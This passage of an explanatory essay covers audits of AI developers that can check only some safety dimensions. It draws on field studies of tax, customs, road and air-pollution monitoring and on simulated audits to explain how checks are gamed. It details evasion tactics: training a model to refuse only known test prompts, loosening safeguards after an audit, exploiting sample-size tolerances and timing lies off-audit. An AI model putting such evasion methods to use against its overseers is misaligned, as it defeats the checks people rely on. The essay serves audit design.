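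Some safety work helps on several dimensions. A better method for training a model to refuse harmful requests may reduce how much the model helps with both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Suppose half of each unit of effort on dimension 1 also counts on dimension 2, which is unchecked. If the budget can grow freely, the higher exposure on dimension 1 now also reduces harm on dimension 2, from 0.763 to 0.669, even though the developer does less work specifically for dimension 2.

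If the budget stays at its initial level, though, total harm still rises, from 1.55 to 1.58, because the developer was already splitting its money between shared and specific work in the way that minimised total harm, and the new exposure changes that split. Wang and Huang also accept that effort on checked dimensions can benefit related unchecked ones, but they argue that some underinvestment remains as long as the relation is imperfect.

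An auditor may also be able to make tasks support each other. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) studies a scheme in which good performance on a visible task triggers an audit of a less visible one. Suppose a developer earns 10 only if it scores well on a visible dimension and then passes an audit of a hidden one. Raising its chance of a good visible score by 10 percentage points is worth 0.5 if it has a 50% chance of passing the audit, and 0.9 if it has a 90% chance. Work on the hidden dimension therefore makes work on the visible one more valuable, and vice versa. The scheme is optimal only under certain assumptions about the monitoring and the agent's attitude to risk. It also can't help with a dimension that nobody is able or allowed to audit.

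The third premise, that the developer knows what the auditor checks, fits current practice well, since contracts usually fix the scope in advance. If the developer in the two-dimension example knew that one dimension would have an exposure of 0.8 and the other 0.2, but thought either was equally likely to be the higher one, it would treat both as 0.5 and have no reason to favour either. Economists have modelled random reward schemes as a remedy for this kind of gaming, but randomness doesn't always help. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), where an agent manipulates its apparent performance on several tests, randomising their order never deters manipulation.

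The last premise is that the unchecked dimensions matter. If they don't, a developer that moves effort away from them does no damage and may even be spending its money better. How much they have to matter depends on the budget. If the developer doubles its budget in the two-dimension example, total harm rises only if harm on dimension 2 counts more than twice as much as harm on dimension 1. Auditors can't assume that an unchecked dimension matters less, because it may go unchecked for reasons unrelated to its importance, such as a shortage of experts or a contract clause.

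Adding up harm across dimensions can also give the wrong answer. Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for its weakest safeguard, so the damage depends mainly on the worst dimension. With the same budget, harm on that dimension rises from 0.845 to 0.935. With no binding budget limit, it stays at 0.845, and such an attacker can do as much harm as before even though the developer spends nearly five times as much on safety.

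## What happened in other fields when only part was checked

Burnat and Davidson say nobody has tested their predictions on real AI developers, who don't publish how much safety work they do on each dimension. The closest evidence comes from tax, customs, public works and air pollution. In each field, a government could check one part of what companies or officials did, and economists found a way to measure some of the rest.

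### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

Companies in Ecuador pay tax on their profit, so they can cut their tax bill by understating revenue or overstating costs. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when the tax authority began checking revenue but still couldn't check most costs.

The authority added up what a company's customers had reported buying from it, and used data on card sales, exports and bank interest. In 2011 and 2012, it emailed almost 8,000 companies that had reported less revenue than these sources indicated, and asked them to amend their returns. The returns covered tax years that had already ended, so the companies could change only what they reported.

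Most companies did nothing. Depending on the tax year, only 11% to 19% amended their returns. When the email stated the authority's revenue figure, companies that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But for each dollar of revenue they added, they also added 96 cents of costs. Taxable profit therefore hardly rose for each dollar of discrepancy:

(1 − 0.96) × 0.93 = 0.037, or 3.7 cents

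If the companies that amended their returns had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more in tax. The emails brought in about $2 million.

Companies that got no email almost never amended an old return, so the emails almost certainly caused the changes. It is less certain that the added costs were false. A company that wants to look small may hide real costs along with real sales, so some companies may have been adding costs they really had. In fact, 26% of all returns listed lower costs than the company's suppliers and import records indicated. Carrillo and colleagues conclude only that at least some of the added costs were probably fake, and point out that companies preferred costs that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Honest mistakes are also unlikely to explain the missing revenue, because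 38% of the companies that raised their revenue had originally reported none.

This is the clearest evidence that checking one item can move misreporting to another. The shift was so complete because both items feed into taxable profit, and the company cares only about that total. Some AI safety claims have the same structure. A developer may argue that a model's risk is low because its dangerous abilities are limited and its safeguards are strong. If an auditor shows that the abilities are greater than reported, the developer can keep its conclusion by claiming that the safeguards are stronger.

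### Customs inspections in the Philippines

The Philippine government hired private firms to inspect imports from certain countries before they left port, but it exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or understating their value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from the nine Asian countries in the programme with imports from countries outside it. Relative to the other countries, the share of imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, and the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Manufacturers in these zones could import materials without inspection or duty, and local informants told Yang that some of the goods ended up on the domestic market. Part of the shift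 may have been legal, since a manufacturer that moved into a zone no longer owed duty on its materials.

Total use of the three routes that avoided inspection (the zones and both sizes of small shipment) rose by an estimated 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.3. Yang therefore couldn't rule out that total avoidance had stayed the same, but the data are also compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. The study is good evidence that importers switched to the zones, but it doesn't show whether this switching replaced all of the avoidance that the inspections had stopped.

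The policy lost money in any case. Yang estimates that over 15 months the government collected $21.9 million more in duty on small shipments, but lost $33.3 million in duty on goods that moved to the zones. It also paid $28.0 million for the extra inspections. Each inspection cost at least $225, more than the $178 duty on a $1,000 shipment at the average tariff of 17.8%.

Yang explains the switch with a model in which each way of smuggling has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company, and a variable cost that rises with the square of the share smuggled. If an importer owes duty *D* on all its goods and smuggles a share *s*, it gains:

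*Ds* − *ks*² − *F*

The best share is *D*/(2*k*), which gives a gain of *D*²/(4*k*) − *F*. In this example, splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a *k* of 100, which inspections raise to 200. Using a zone has a fixed cost of 20 and a *k* of 62.5.

| Duty owed | Gain from splitting, before and after | Gain from using a zone | Importer's choice | Share of goods smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.25, then 3.125 | −10 | Keeps splitting | 25%, then 12.5% |
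| 100 | 25, then 12.5 | 20 | Moves to a zone | 50%, then 80% |

The same inspections halve smuggling by the small importer and increase smuggling by the large one. The large importer had avoided the zone because of the fixed cost, but once it pays that cost, it can smuggle more cheaply than before. The customs records fit this explanation, because more goods moved to the zones in product groups with high tariffs and large import volumes.

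### Village roads and street crime

Checks can also reduce the total amount of cheating even when people find another way to cheat. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment with more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. In about half of the villages, the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%, and the people in charge of the road knew it. Independent engineers then estimated what each road had really cost, and the difference between the official cost and their estimate was counted as missing money.

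According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, the audits reduced missing money from 27.7% of spending to 19.2%, although many people considered the audit agency corrupt. Villages used more materials in their roads and did not report higher prices to make up for it. But village elites gave more jobs to their relatives, which audits are less likely to detect.

Hiring relatives is displacement, but it doesn't cancel the benefit as added costs did in Ecuador. If a relative does the work for normal pay, the road is just as good, although the job may have gone to the wrong person. A job for a relative is also a poor substitute for the cash an official wanted. The drop of 8.5 percentage points already allows for money that officials took from one part of the budget instead of another, because the engineers estimated the cost of the whole project.

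Even the certainty of an audit reduced the missing money by less than a third. In the inspection game, theft continues despite certain inspection if inspectors miss much of it or the consequences are too mild. The consequences seem to have mattered here, since J-PAL reports that audits worked best where officials faced an election soon.

Research on crime gives further reason to doubt that displacement is usually large. Yang writes that earlier studies typically found little or no displacement. He cites DiNardo and Lemieux, who found that when American states raised the drinking age, young people replaced only a small amount of alcohol with marijuana. He also lists Ayres and Levitt's study of Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police trace a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so the transmitters also help protect cars that don't.

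These results deserve as much weight as the Philippine one, but most of the earlier studies treated displacement as a side issue, and researchers can only find it where they look. If the customs records had listed each shipment's value but not its destination, the same inspections would have looked like a success. Yang had this problem too, because his data did not cover smuggling that bypassed customs.

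### Cleaner air on monitored days

American counties have to keep fine-particle air pollution below national limits. Many monitoring sites took measurements only one day in six, because that cost about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published each year's monitoring dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine air pollution on the other five days.

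Around the 1,193 sites on this schedule, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. No such gap appeared around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same schedule but measured pollutants without a legal limit. The gap grew to more than 7% after a month in which a county's readings were above the level of the annual limit, and vanished when readings were far below it. This pattern is hard to explain unless somebody was reducing pollution on monitored days.

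Local governments probably contributed to the gap. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to do so on a monitored day. These warnings can explain only some of the gap, since Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. Gaps were also larger in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute a lot and often run below full capacity, so they may find it easier to cut back for a day.

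A gap of 7% can change whether a county appears to meet the limit. Suppose monitors record an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre, just under the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. If the air is 7% dirtier on the other five days, the true average is (14.5 + 5 × 15.5) / 6, or about 15.3. The limit applies to a three-year average, so a county would have to keep up the gap for all three years to benefit this much.

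A gap between monitored and unmonitored days is evidence of displacement only if monitoring caused pollution to rise on the unmonitored days. Zou found that when monitoring sites on the six-day schedule closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had cut back on monitored days without making up for it on other days, so monitoring reduced pollution slightly but made air quality over the whole year look better than it was.

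The evidence against displacement is weaker than it looks, though. A rise of only about 0.3% on each of the other five days would cancel a 1.6% cut on one day. Even the estimated 0.87% rise in overall pollution after the closures was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a rise of about 0.3% could easily have gone undetected.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looked for the same problem in newer data, from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days around sites that measured one day in three, but the result for sites that measured one day in six was inconclusive. Zou had found almost the reverse, with a gap around one-in-three-day sites that was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. He had suggested that doubling the monitoring frequency might greatly reduce gaming,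 but the newer results cast doubt on that.

The two studies cover different years and measure pollution differently. The newer one combines satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so its estimates might shift for technical reasons on days when a monitor is off. The EPA Office of Inspector General examined sites individually and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days at 35.7% of the sites that did not measure daily, and cleaner air at some others. The office found no sign of malicious behaviour at any specific site but warned that a published schedule lets companies time their emissions. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the schedule.

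Monitors that should run every day can also be off when pollution is high. An earlier EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors were off more often on highly polluted days than on other days. This pattern doesn't prove intent, because an agency might switch off a monitor before a bad day, much as a developer might leave out a bad test run, but heavy smoke could also clog a filter.

Another American programme, the Acid Rain Program, limits sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and penalises missing data. Zou said in an interview with Resources for the Future that if a plant reports too little data, the EPA fills each gap with the highest recent value. Plants therefore gain nothing by switching off a monitor when emissions are high. Their data are very nearly complete, and Zou credits the rule, although nobody compared similar plants with and without it.

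### Volkswagen and the known test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test and switched on full emission controls only then. Lawyers call such software a defeat device. Researchers measured the cars' exhaust during normal driving and found that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

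Zou compares the Volkswagen scandal to the gap in air quality, because in both cases pollution was lower than normal during the measurement. But local governments could only reduce pollution for a day at a time, while Volkswagen had automated the reduction. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have had almost no chance of detecting the cheating, because every car would have passed.

An AI developer could do something similar without hidden software. If it knows the prompts an auditor will use, it can train the model to refuse those prompts and close variants. The score would improve, but someone who worded a harmful request differently might still get an answer. A developer could also keep its safeguards strict while an auditor tests the model, then loosen them after release because customers complain about refusals.

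### What separates large from small displacement

The studies differ in how easily people could switch to something unchecked, what they knew about the checks, and what happened to those who got caught:

| Setting | Available substitute | What people knew | Consequences | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in Ecuador | Another line on the same form | The exact discrepancy, in two of three rounds | Weak | Almost complete |
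| Customs in the Philippines | Duty-free zones, costly to enter but cheap to use | The value above which inspections applied | Uncertain, since customs officers could ignore inspectors' reports | Large, but imprecisely measured |
| Roads in Indonesia | Jobs for relatives | That an audit was certain | Stronger before an election | Partial, with a clear fall in missing money |
| Air in the United States | More pollution on other days | The full calendar | Costly restrictions for the whole county | None detected |

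The cost of a substitute method of evasion matters more than its similarity to the original. After the Philippine reform, the most similar method would have been to avoid inspection by splitting goods into shipments worth less than $500. Hardly any importers did this, probably because packing and shipping so many small parcels costs too much. They preferred the zones, which were a bigger change but cheaper once an importer had access. In Ecuador, the substitute cost almost nothing, since a company could add costs to its tax return without sending any documents.

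Predictable checks make it easier to game the unchecked part, as the air monitors and Volkswagen both illustrate. But secrecy doesn't always help, because keeping people uncertain about a check is only useful if they lose something by guessing wrong. The first round of Ecuadorian emails did not state how much revenue the authority had found. If companies had feared being caught in a second lie, they might have reported everything. Instead, they added only 36 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and offset about 94% of that by reporting higher costs.

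Most companies in Ecuador ignored the tax authority's notices to amend their returns, partly because they risked little by doing so. The authority could prosecute a company for failing to amend its return only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, and it had emailed the notices to save money. Carrillo and colleagues contrast these companies with American employees, most of whom report their wages accurately because they know that the government will almost certainly notice and prosecute a discrepancy.

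A larger penalty can increase gaming if it applies only to what inspectors measure. American counties near the pollution limit had the most to lose from a bad reading, and they had the largest gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. A penalty for hiding pollution on unmonitored days would have reduced gaming, but enforcing it would have required measuring pollution on those days.

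AI developers resemble the cases with large displacement in some respects. They usually know the scope of an audit in advance, the legal penalties are small compared with the value of a release, and a large developer can afford the fixed cost of finding a way around a check. But the substitute may be much less convenient, since moving specialised staff between dimensions is harder than inventing a cost, which a company can do in minutes.

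### How far the evidence carries over to AI

None of these studies tests the theory of shared budgets, in which a developer takes skilled staff away from unchecked work. Companies in Ecuador only changed numbers on a form, and importers in the Philippines chose the cheapest way to bring in goods. The air pollution study comes closest because it concerns real activity that companies can move from one day to another, but it found no clear sign that they did. The field evidence is therefore stronger for misreporting that moves between claims supporting the same conclusion than for staff being moved away from unchecked safety work.

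The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors can't fill this gap either, since it didn't track whether plants cut back on something that nobody measured.

The studies would be hard to repeat with AI developers, partly because what is being measured keeps changing. A dollar of revenue meant the same in each of the three tax years in Ecuador, but Anthropic changed its description of one biological threshold within a single spring, and every new model comes with new abilities, safeguards and test software. If a model did worse than its predecessor on an unchecked dimension, the developer might have neglected that dimension, the test might have become harder, or the new model might be harder to make safe because it is more capable.

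Researchers also lack an independent measurement like the satellite data, which covered every day whether or not a ground monitor was running. They can test a public model on any subject, but they need the developer's help to test it without safeguards. If the developer expects such tests, the dimension is being checked, so the researchers can't learn how the developer would have treated it if it were unchecked.

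Finally, a regulator would have very few AI developers to compare. Olken had more than 600 road projects and Zou more than 1,000 monitoring sites, so chance differences between individual cases largely averaged out. Suppose a regulator picked three of six developers at random for deeper audits, and all three then did less work on unaudited dimensions than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, so even if the audits had no effect, this result would occur by chance one time in 20.

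## How to design an audit that cannot check everything

Suppose a system card makes one claim on each of 20 dimensions, and the auditor can check only five. In the inspection game, a developer stopped gaining from a false claim once the auditor checked it 25% of the time. If the auditor always checks the same five dimensions, the developer can lie about the other 15 without being caught. If she instead picks five at random and keeps her choice secret until the reports are in, each dimension has a 25% chance of being checked, which is just enough to deter lies on all 20. A sixth check would add some margin by raising the chance to 30%, at which point the developer would lose 0.4 on average from each lie.

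### What a secret draw requires

The draw has to stay secret until the developer can no longer act on it. If the auditor names her five dimensions two months before the reports are due, the developer can still move staff to them and adjust its claims on the rest.

The developer also has to keep its records on all 20 dimensions ready and open to the auditor, even though the auditor will look at only five. A secret draw therefore requires much broader access than auditors usually get under current contracts, but hardly any more of their time.

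Each side may suspect the other of cheating. To prove later that she didn't pick the dimensions for convenience, the auditor can draw them early and publish a hash of the result. There are only 15,504 ways to choose five dimensions from 20, so the developer could hash every one and find the match. To prevent this, the auditor has to add a long random string to the result before hashing it, and reveal the string afterwards.

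A purely random draw may pick four biology dimensions when the auditor has only one biologist. She can avoid this by sorting the 20 dimensions into five fields of four and drawing one from each. Every dimension still has a 25% chance of being picked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends something similar for audits of how well people inside an AI developer understand a component, experiment or modification. Auditors would choose most targets at their discretion but pick some at random or by sampling from each organisational unit, so that they can track trends.

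If 25% of audits would end in failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, according to the proposal's calculation. At a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

### When five random checks are too few

Some checks cost much more than others. Suppose the auditor has a budget of 5 units. A check costs 1 unit on 16 of the dimensions and 6 units on the other four, which need expert exercises. Checking every dimension 25% of the time then costs 0.25 × (16 × 1 + 4 × 6) = 10 units on average, twice her budget.

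Weak checks have the same effect. If detection power is 40% instead of 80%, she needs ten checks instead of five. Below 20%, even checking all 20 would not deter the developer.

The calculation also assumes a separate penalty of 8 for every exposed lie. If the developer lies on all 20 dimensions, five checks expose four of the lies on average, and the other 16 gain it 32. Four penalties of 8 cancel that gain exactly. But if the developer faces only one penalty of 8 however many lies the auditor finds, for instance because the penalty is a single scandal, it gains 24 overall. A developer that has decided to lie on one dimension then benefits from lying on all of them.

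The auditor can respond by promising to check everything as soon as she exposes one lie. A developer that lies on all 20 dimensions will almost certainly trigger the full audit, which will miss about four of the lies. Those four are worth 8 in total to the developer, and the single penalty cancels that gain. Full audits are expensive, but the auditor has to pay for one only if somebody lies.

### When announcing the test works better

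Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether teachers should tell students exactly what an exam will cover, and compares the problem to deterring drivers from speeding. The answer depends on how much effort learning and monitoring take. Announcing the exact requirements is better for students who find learning hard.

The same reasoning applies to neglect. Suppose a developer uses a fixed amount of resources to bring one dimension up to standard, loses 8 for each failed check, and is always caught when a neglected dimension is checked. With five secret checks on 20 dimensions, the developer loses an average of 0.25 × 8 = 2 for each dimension it neglects. If the five checks are announced, it loses 8 for each of those dimensions it neglects and nothing for neglecting the other 15.

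| Cost of the work per dimension | Dimensions brought up to standard, secret draw | Dimensions brought up to standard, announced checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the auditor spreads her checks so thinly that the developer ignores all of them. But she can do better than announcing five dimensions if she announces a shortlist of 13 and secretly draws five of those to check. The developer's expected loss from neglecting any one of the 13 is then 5/13 × 8 ≈ 3.1, slightly more than the 3 for doing the work, so it brings all 13 up to standard. With 14 on the list, the expected loss drops below 3 and the developer neglects them all.

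Secrecy is therefore better when penalties are high compared with the cost of safety work, and a shortlist is better when they are low. The auditor has to know the developer's costs fairly well to get the length of the list right, so a cautious auditor would list fewer than 13 dimensions. She should also include the most dangerous ones, since the developer will do no work on the rest.

An auditor can announce which dimension it will check without revealing the questions. Students who know that an exam covers fractions still have to learn fractions, unless they have also seen the questions and can just learn the answers. Likewise, an AI developer that knows the exact prompts only has to prepare for those prompts.

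### Five ways to game a series of reports

An auditor may also be unable to check every time period. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that files 12 reports, one every six months, as large online platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act. Each report gives a rate between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful posts that the platform removed in time, and the number of cases it is based on. The true rate drifts randomly from one report to the next.

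The company follows one of five strategies:

- **Delay:** it reports the rate from two periods earlier.
- **Drift:** it always adds 5 percentage points to the true rate.
- **Cherry-pick:** it makes five estimates with a standard deviation of 4 points and reports the highest.
- **Attrition:** whenever the true rate is below 40%, it bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points.
- **Off-audit drift:** it reports honestly when it expects an audit and adds 5 points otherwise.

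The auditor commits to one of five policies:

- **One-shot:** she audits only the sixth report.
- **Periodic:** she audits every third report, four in all.
- **Scheduled random:** she audits four reports chosen at random, but the company knows which.
- **Minimum sample:** she follows the periodic schedule and also flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases.
- **Escalation:** she audits the fifth and ninth reports, and if she finds a gap of more than 4 points, she audits every report after that.

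In an audit, she learns the true rate *m* and compares it with the reported rate *m̂*. Because a rate based on *n* cases is uncertain, she allows for some error and flags the report only if:

|*m̂* − *m*| > 1.96 × √(*m̂*(1 − *m̂*)/*n*)

This formula has a loophole: a company gets more room to lie by supplying less evidence. If the company reports 40% based on 1,000 cases, the tolerance is 3.0 points, so a 5-point falsehood exceeds it. With 100 cases, the tolerance grows to 9.6 points and the same falsehood passes. It passes whenever the reported 40% is based on fewer than about 369 cases.

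Burnat and Davidson prove in a short lemma that an auditor who follows a fixed schedule and uses only this tolerance test can't stop a company from telling a falsehood that is too large for the 1,000-case tolerance but fits within the 100-case one. If she skips even one report, the company can tell the falsehood there and be honest in the rest. Auditing every report closes that gap, but the company can then use 100 cases every time, which keeps the falsehood within the tolerance.

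### What the simulated audits caught

The table shows the average number of reports the company filed before the auditor flagged one, over 30 simulated runs. Runs without a flag count as 12. The number in brackets measures the error in unaudited reports, with each report's error multiplied by the number of cases it covers. A report that misstates a result by 5 percentage points for 1,000 cases adds 50.

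| Strategy | One-shot | Periodic | Scheduled random | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 (225) | 6.4 (163) | 7.2 (169) | 6.4 (163) | 8.7 (164) |
| Drift | 5.0 (550) | 2.0 (400) | 1.3 (400) | 2.0 (400) | 4.0 (200) |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 (507) | 2.7 (375) | 2.3 (379) | 2.7 (375) | 4.4 (236) |
| Attrition | Never (54) | Never (39) | Never (40) | Never → 2.0 (39) | Never (20) |
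| Off-audit drift | Never (550) | Never (400) | Never (400) | Never (400) | Never (500) |

The attrition runs start from a true rate of 30% so that the strategy is nearly always active. The other runs start from 50%. The arrow marks the only cell where the 500-case minimum changes the outcome. The tolerance test alone never flags attrition, but the 500-case minimum flags it after two reports.

The minimum sample closes the loophole in the formula, but it also flags honest companies that have few cases to report. A company can still lie within the tolerance, which is 4.3 points when it reports 40% on exactly 500 cases.

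Escalation halves the hidden error from drift, because the auditor checks every report after the first suspicious one. Attrition also triggers escalation, since a 5-point gap is enough to make her suspicious. She then audits eight reports instead of two, but never formally flags any of them, because each gap stays within the 100-case tolerance. Escalation does worse than periodic audits against off-audit drift. The company is honest in the two reports it expects her to audit, so she never becomes suspicious and doesn't check the other ten.

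The bracketed numbers for attrition are misleadingly low because they cover only the 100 cases in each report. The false rate also misrepresents the 900 cases that the company left out. Counted the same way over all 12 reports, the omitted cases add about 534 under every policy. Burnat and Davidson warn against summing the two figures or treating either as a measure of social harm.

Only a private schedule stopped off-audit drift. In a separate test, the auditor again drew four of the twelve reports at random, but didn't tell the company which. A company that lied in every report was flagged after 1.3 reports on average, and one that guessed the schedule and lied in the other eight was flagged after 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. But the test didn't include a more careful company, such as one that lies in a single report, which would have a two in three chance of escaping four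 random audits.

Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. When honest reports contained ordinary sampling error, the auditor flagged about 5% of those she audited. Over four audits, she accused 16.5% to 19.5% of honest companies at least once. A stricter standard of proof, the Bonferroni correction, cut this to between 4% and 6.5%, but it also let cherry-picking under periodic audits last for 4.2 reports instead of 2.7.

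The simulated company has no profits or penalties and never changes its strategy, even after being flagged, so the results can't show which strategy a real company would choose. The auditor also learns the true rate without error, which no auditor of AI safety can do. Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers to make the loopholes appear. But the loopholes follow from the tolerance formula and the public schedule, and an AI developer that reports its model's refusal rate every month could use both.

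### Scoring every case at its worst version

A developer can also improve a score by choosing a favourable version of each case. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this in recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos people see. To measure how much harmful content a platform recommends, an auditor has a classifier score each item from 0 to 1. The same harmful video may score 0.85 with one caption and 0.10 with another. The platform can improve its score by switching captions, even though people see just as much harm.

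The proposed remedy is to group all versions of the same content into a class and give each version the highest score in its class. The video then scores 0.85 whatever its caption. Any correction that gives all versions the same score and never lowers an original score must give each version at least its class's highest original score, so this remedy raises scores as little as possible.

The corrected score also limits how much harm a platform can hide. Let *α* be the lowest score that any harmful class receives after the correction. Each harmful recommendation then adds at least *α* to the total, so if a share *H* of recommendations is harmful, the average score is at least *αH*. Therefore:

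*H* ≤ average score / *α*

In the paper's example, the auditor accepts platforms with an average score of up to 0.20. She can guarantee the ceilings in the second column, and the third column gives the harmful share that a platform would choose if it wanted as much engagement as possible:

| How the auditor scores each version | Guaranteed ceiling on harmful share | Harmful share the platform chooses |
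|---|---|---|
| By its own score | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0 | 100% |
| By the average of its class | 0.20 / 0.475 = 0.421 | 14.6% |
| By the worst score in its class | 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235 | 7.4% |

A ceiling of 2.0 is useless, since a share can't exceed 1. In 500 randomly generated synthetic examples, worst-in-class scoring reduced the average harmful share from 100% to 11.6%. Every harmful class in these examples contained a version that the classifier recognises easily. If every version in some harmful class scored below 0.05, the ceiling would rise to at least 4 and guarantee nothing. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such classes separately as uncertified.

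The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If each version has up to an 18% chance of a wrong label, the auditor has to add 0.18 to her ceiling on the expected harmful share. With an *α* of 0.90, the ceiling rises from 0.222 to 0.402. The 18% limit has to hold for every version, not just on average, because the platform could recommend mainly the few versions with wrong labels. Checking the labels takes fairly little work when no special expertise is needed. If three people each check 20 versions at a minute per version, they spend an hour in total.

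### What transfers to AI safety tests

In a test of an AI model, the versions could be different wordings of one harmful request. A developer may report the wording that its model refuses most reliably, or train the model on the wordings it expects in the test. Under worst-in-class scoring, the model fails a request if it helps with any wording of it. If the model helps with 2 of 100 requests in their standard wording, but with 10 of them in at least one wording, its failure rate is 10%.

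The guarantee about total harm doesn't transfer to AI models. A recommender platform decides what people see, so the auditor can reason about every mix of content it might choose. With an AI model, users choose the requests, and an attacker can invent a wording nobody has listed. The paper also excludes new kinds of versions and bargaining over the classes, and both are likely when a developer helps design its own test.

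Worst-in-class scores also get worse as the auditor adds wordings. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing each wording of a request, it will fail at least one wording for about 10% of requests when there are five wordings, and for 33% when there are 20. Auditors should therefore compare models only on the same number of wordings. They also shouldn't use the worst score to deal with pure measurement noise, because the lowest of several equally good estimates understates a model's safety by as much as the highest overstates it.

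### Giving some dimensions more checks

The opening example treated all 20 dimensions alike, but a developer usually has more to gain from lying about some than about others. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to distribute scarce evaluators. In these games, a defender announces the probability of protecting each target, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks one target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used security games to plan patrols.

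Suppose a developer would gain 5, 3 or 1 from an undetected lie on three different dimensions, and loses 1 if caught. The auditor has one check, which never misses a lie. If she checks each dimension a third of the time, a lie on the first brings the developer 5 − 6 × 1/3 = 3 on average. She does better by making the tempting lies equally attractive:

| Dimension | Gain from an undetected lie | Checking rate | Average gain from lying |
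|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 60% | 5 − 6 × 0.6 = 1.4 |
| Second | 3 | 40% | 3 − 4 × 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Third | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The most a developer can gain from one lie is now 1.4 instead of 3. The third dimension needs no checks, because a developer that can tell only one lie would lie about a different dimension.

But an AI developer can lie on all three dimensions, which would gain it 3.8 under this plan. To minimise that total, the auditor should check the first dimension five times in six, which is just enough to deter lies there, and the second one time in six. The total then falls to about 3.3. So a plan designed for an attacker with one target can be wrong for a developer that games several dimensions at once.

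Kim and colleagues mainly propose a different use, sending reviewers to the fields where a model's undetected failures would be worst, such as medicine, where errors may be rarer than in coding but do more harm. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial with AI evaluators. They acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate, particularly for rare disasters, and that human experts and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes. Burnat and Davidson's proposed allocation method for private audits also depends on payoff estimates, because it requires predicting how a developer will divide its effort.

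### Deciding how much each test should count

An auditor who combines many results into one score also influences where a developer puts its effort. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks to AI benchmarks, which usually give every question the same weight. For a single question, let *w* be its value to society, *x* how easily a developer can improve its model's performance on it, *s* the variance of the result and *r* the developer's aversion to risk. If the question has a weight of *v*, the developer raises performance by *xv*, at a cost of ½*xv*². Society's net benefit is:

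*wxv* − ½*xv*² − ½*rsv*²

The last term is the cost of the risk that the developer bears. The benefit is greatest when:

*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*)

Two equally valuable questions, both with *w* = 1, can have different best weights. If the first has *x* = 4 and *rs* = 1, its best weight is 0.8, while a second with *x* = 1 and *rs* = 4 has a best weight of 0.2, because effort on it achieves less and the result depends more on luck. When work on one question also improves performance on others, the designer has to calculate all the weights together.

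Haupt and colleagues estimated the three factors separately for questions from a public collection called OLMES. They measured value with a survey of which tasks workers want AI to automate or help with. By this standard, each of the 52 mathematics questions they compared was worse than at least one general-knowledge question. The cheapest way to improve a model's performance was training on example answers for 50% of questions, reinforcement learning for 35% and more basic training for 14%. HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks models to complete short passages, had about three times as much unexplained noise as a broad test of academic knowledge.

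These estimates come from models far smaller than current ones, and the researchers didn't calculate a final set of weights. They also note that workers' preferences leave out effects on safety. A safety auditor would have to replace *w* with the harm a failure could do, which is much harder to survey.

Applied mechanically, the formula could also give little weight to a dangerous ability because it is hard to reduce and hard to measure. If the noise comes from the test itself, the auditor can average four runs, which cuts *rs* for the second question from 4 to 1 and raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.5. She should also keep a separate minimum for each dangerous dimension, since any weighted average lets a good result on one offset a bad result on another.

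### Comparing the remedies

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has priced these remedies for AI developers.

| Remedy | Main cost | Gaming it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret random draw | Access to records on every dimension | Misreporting and neglect where the developer expects no check | Lies that pay even at the average checking rate |
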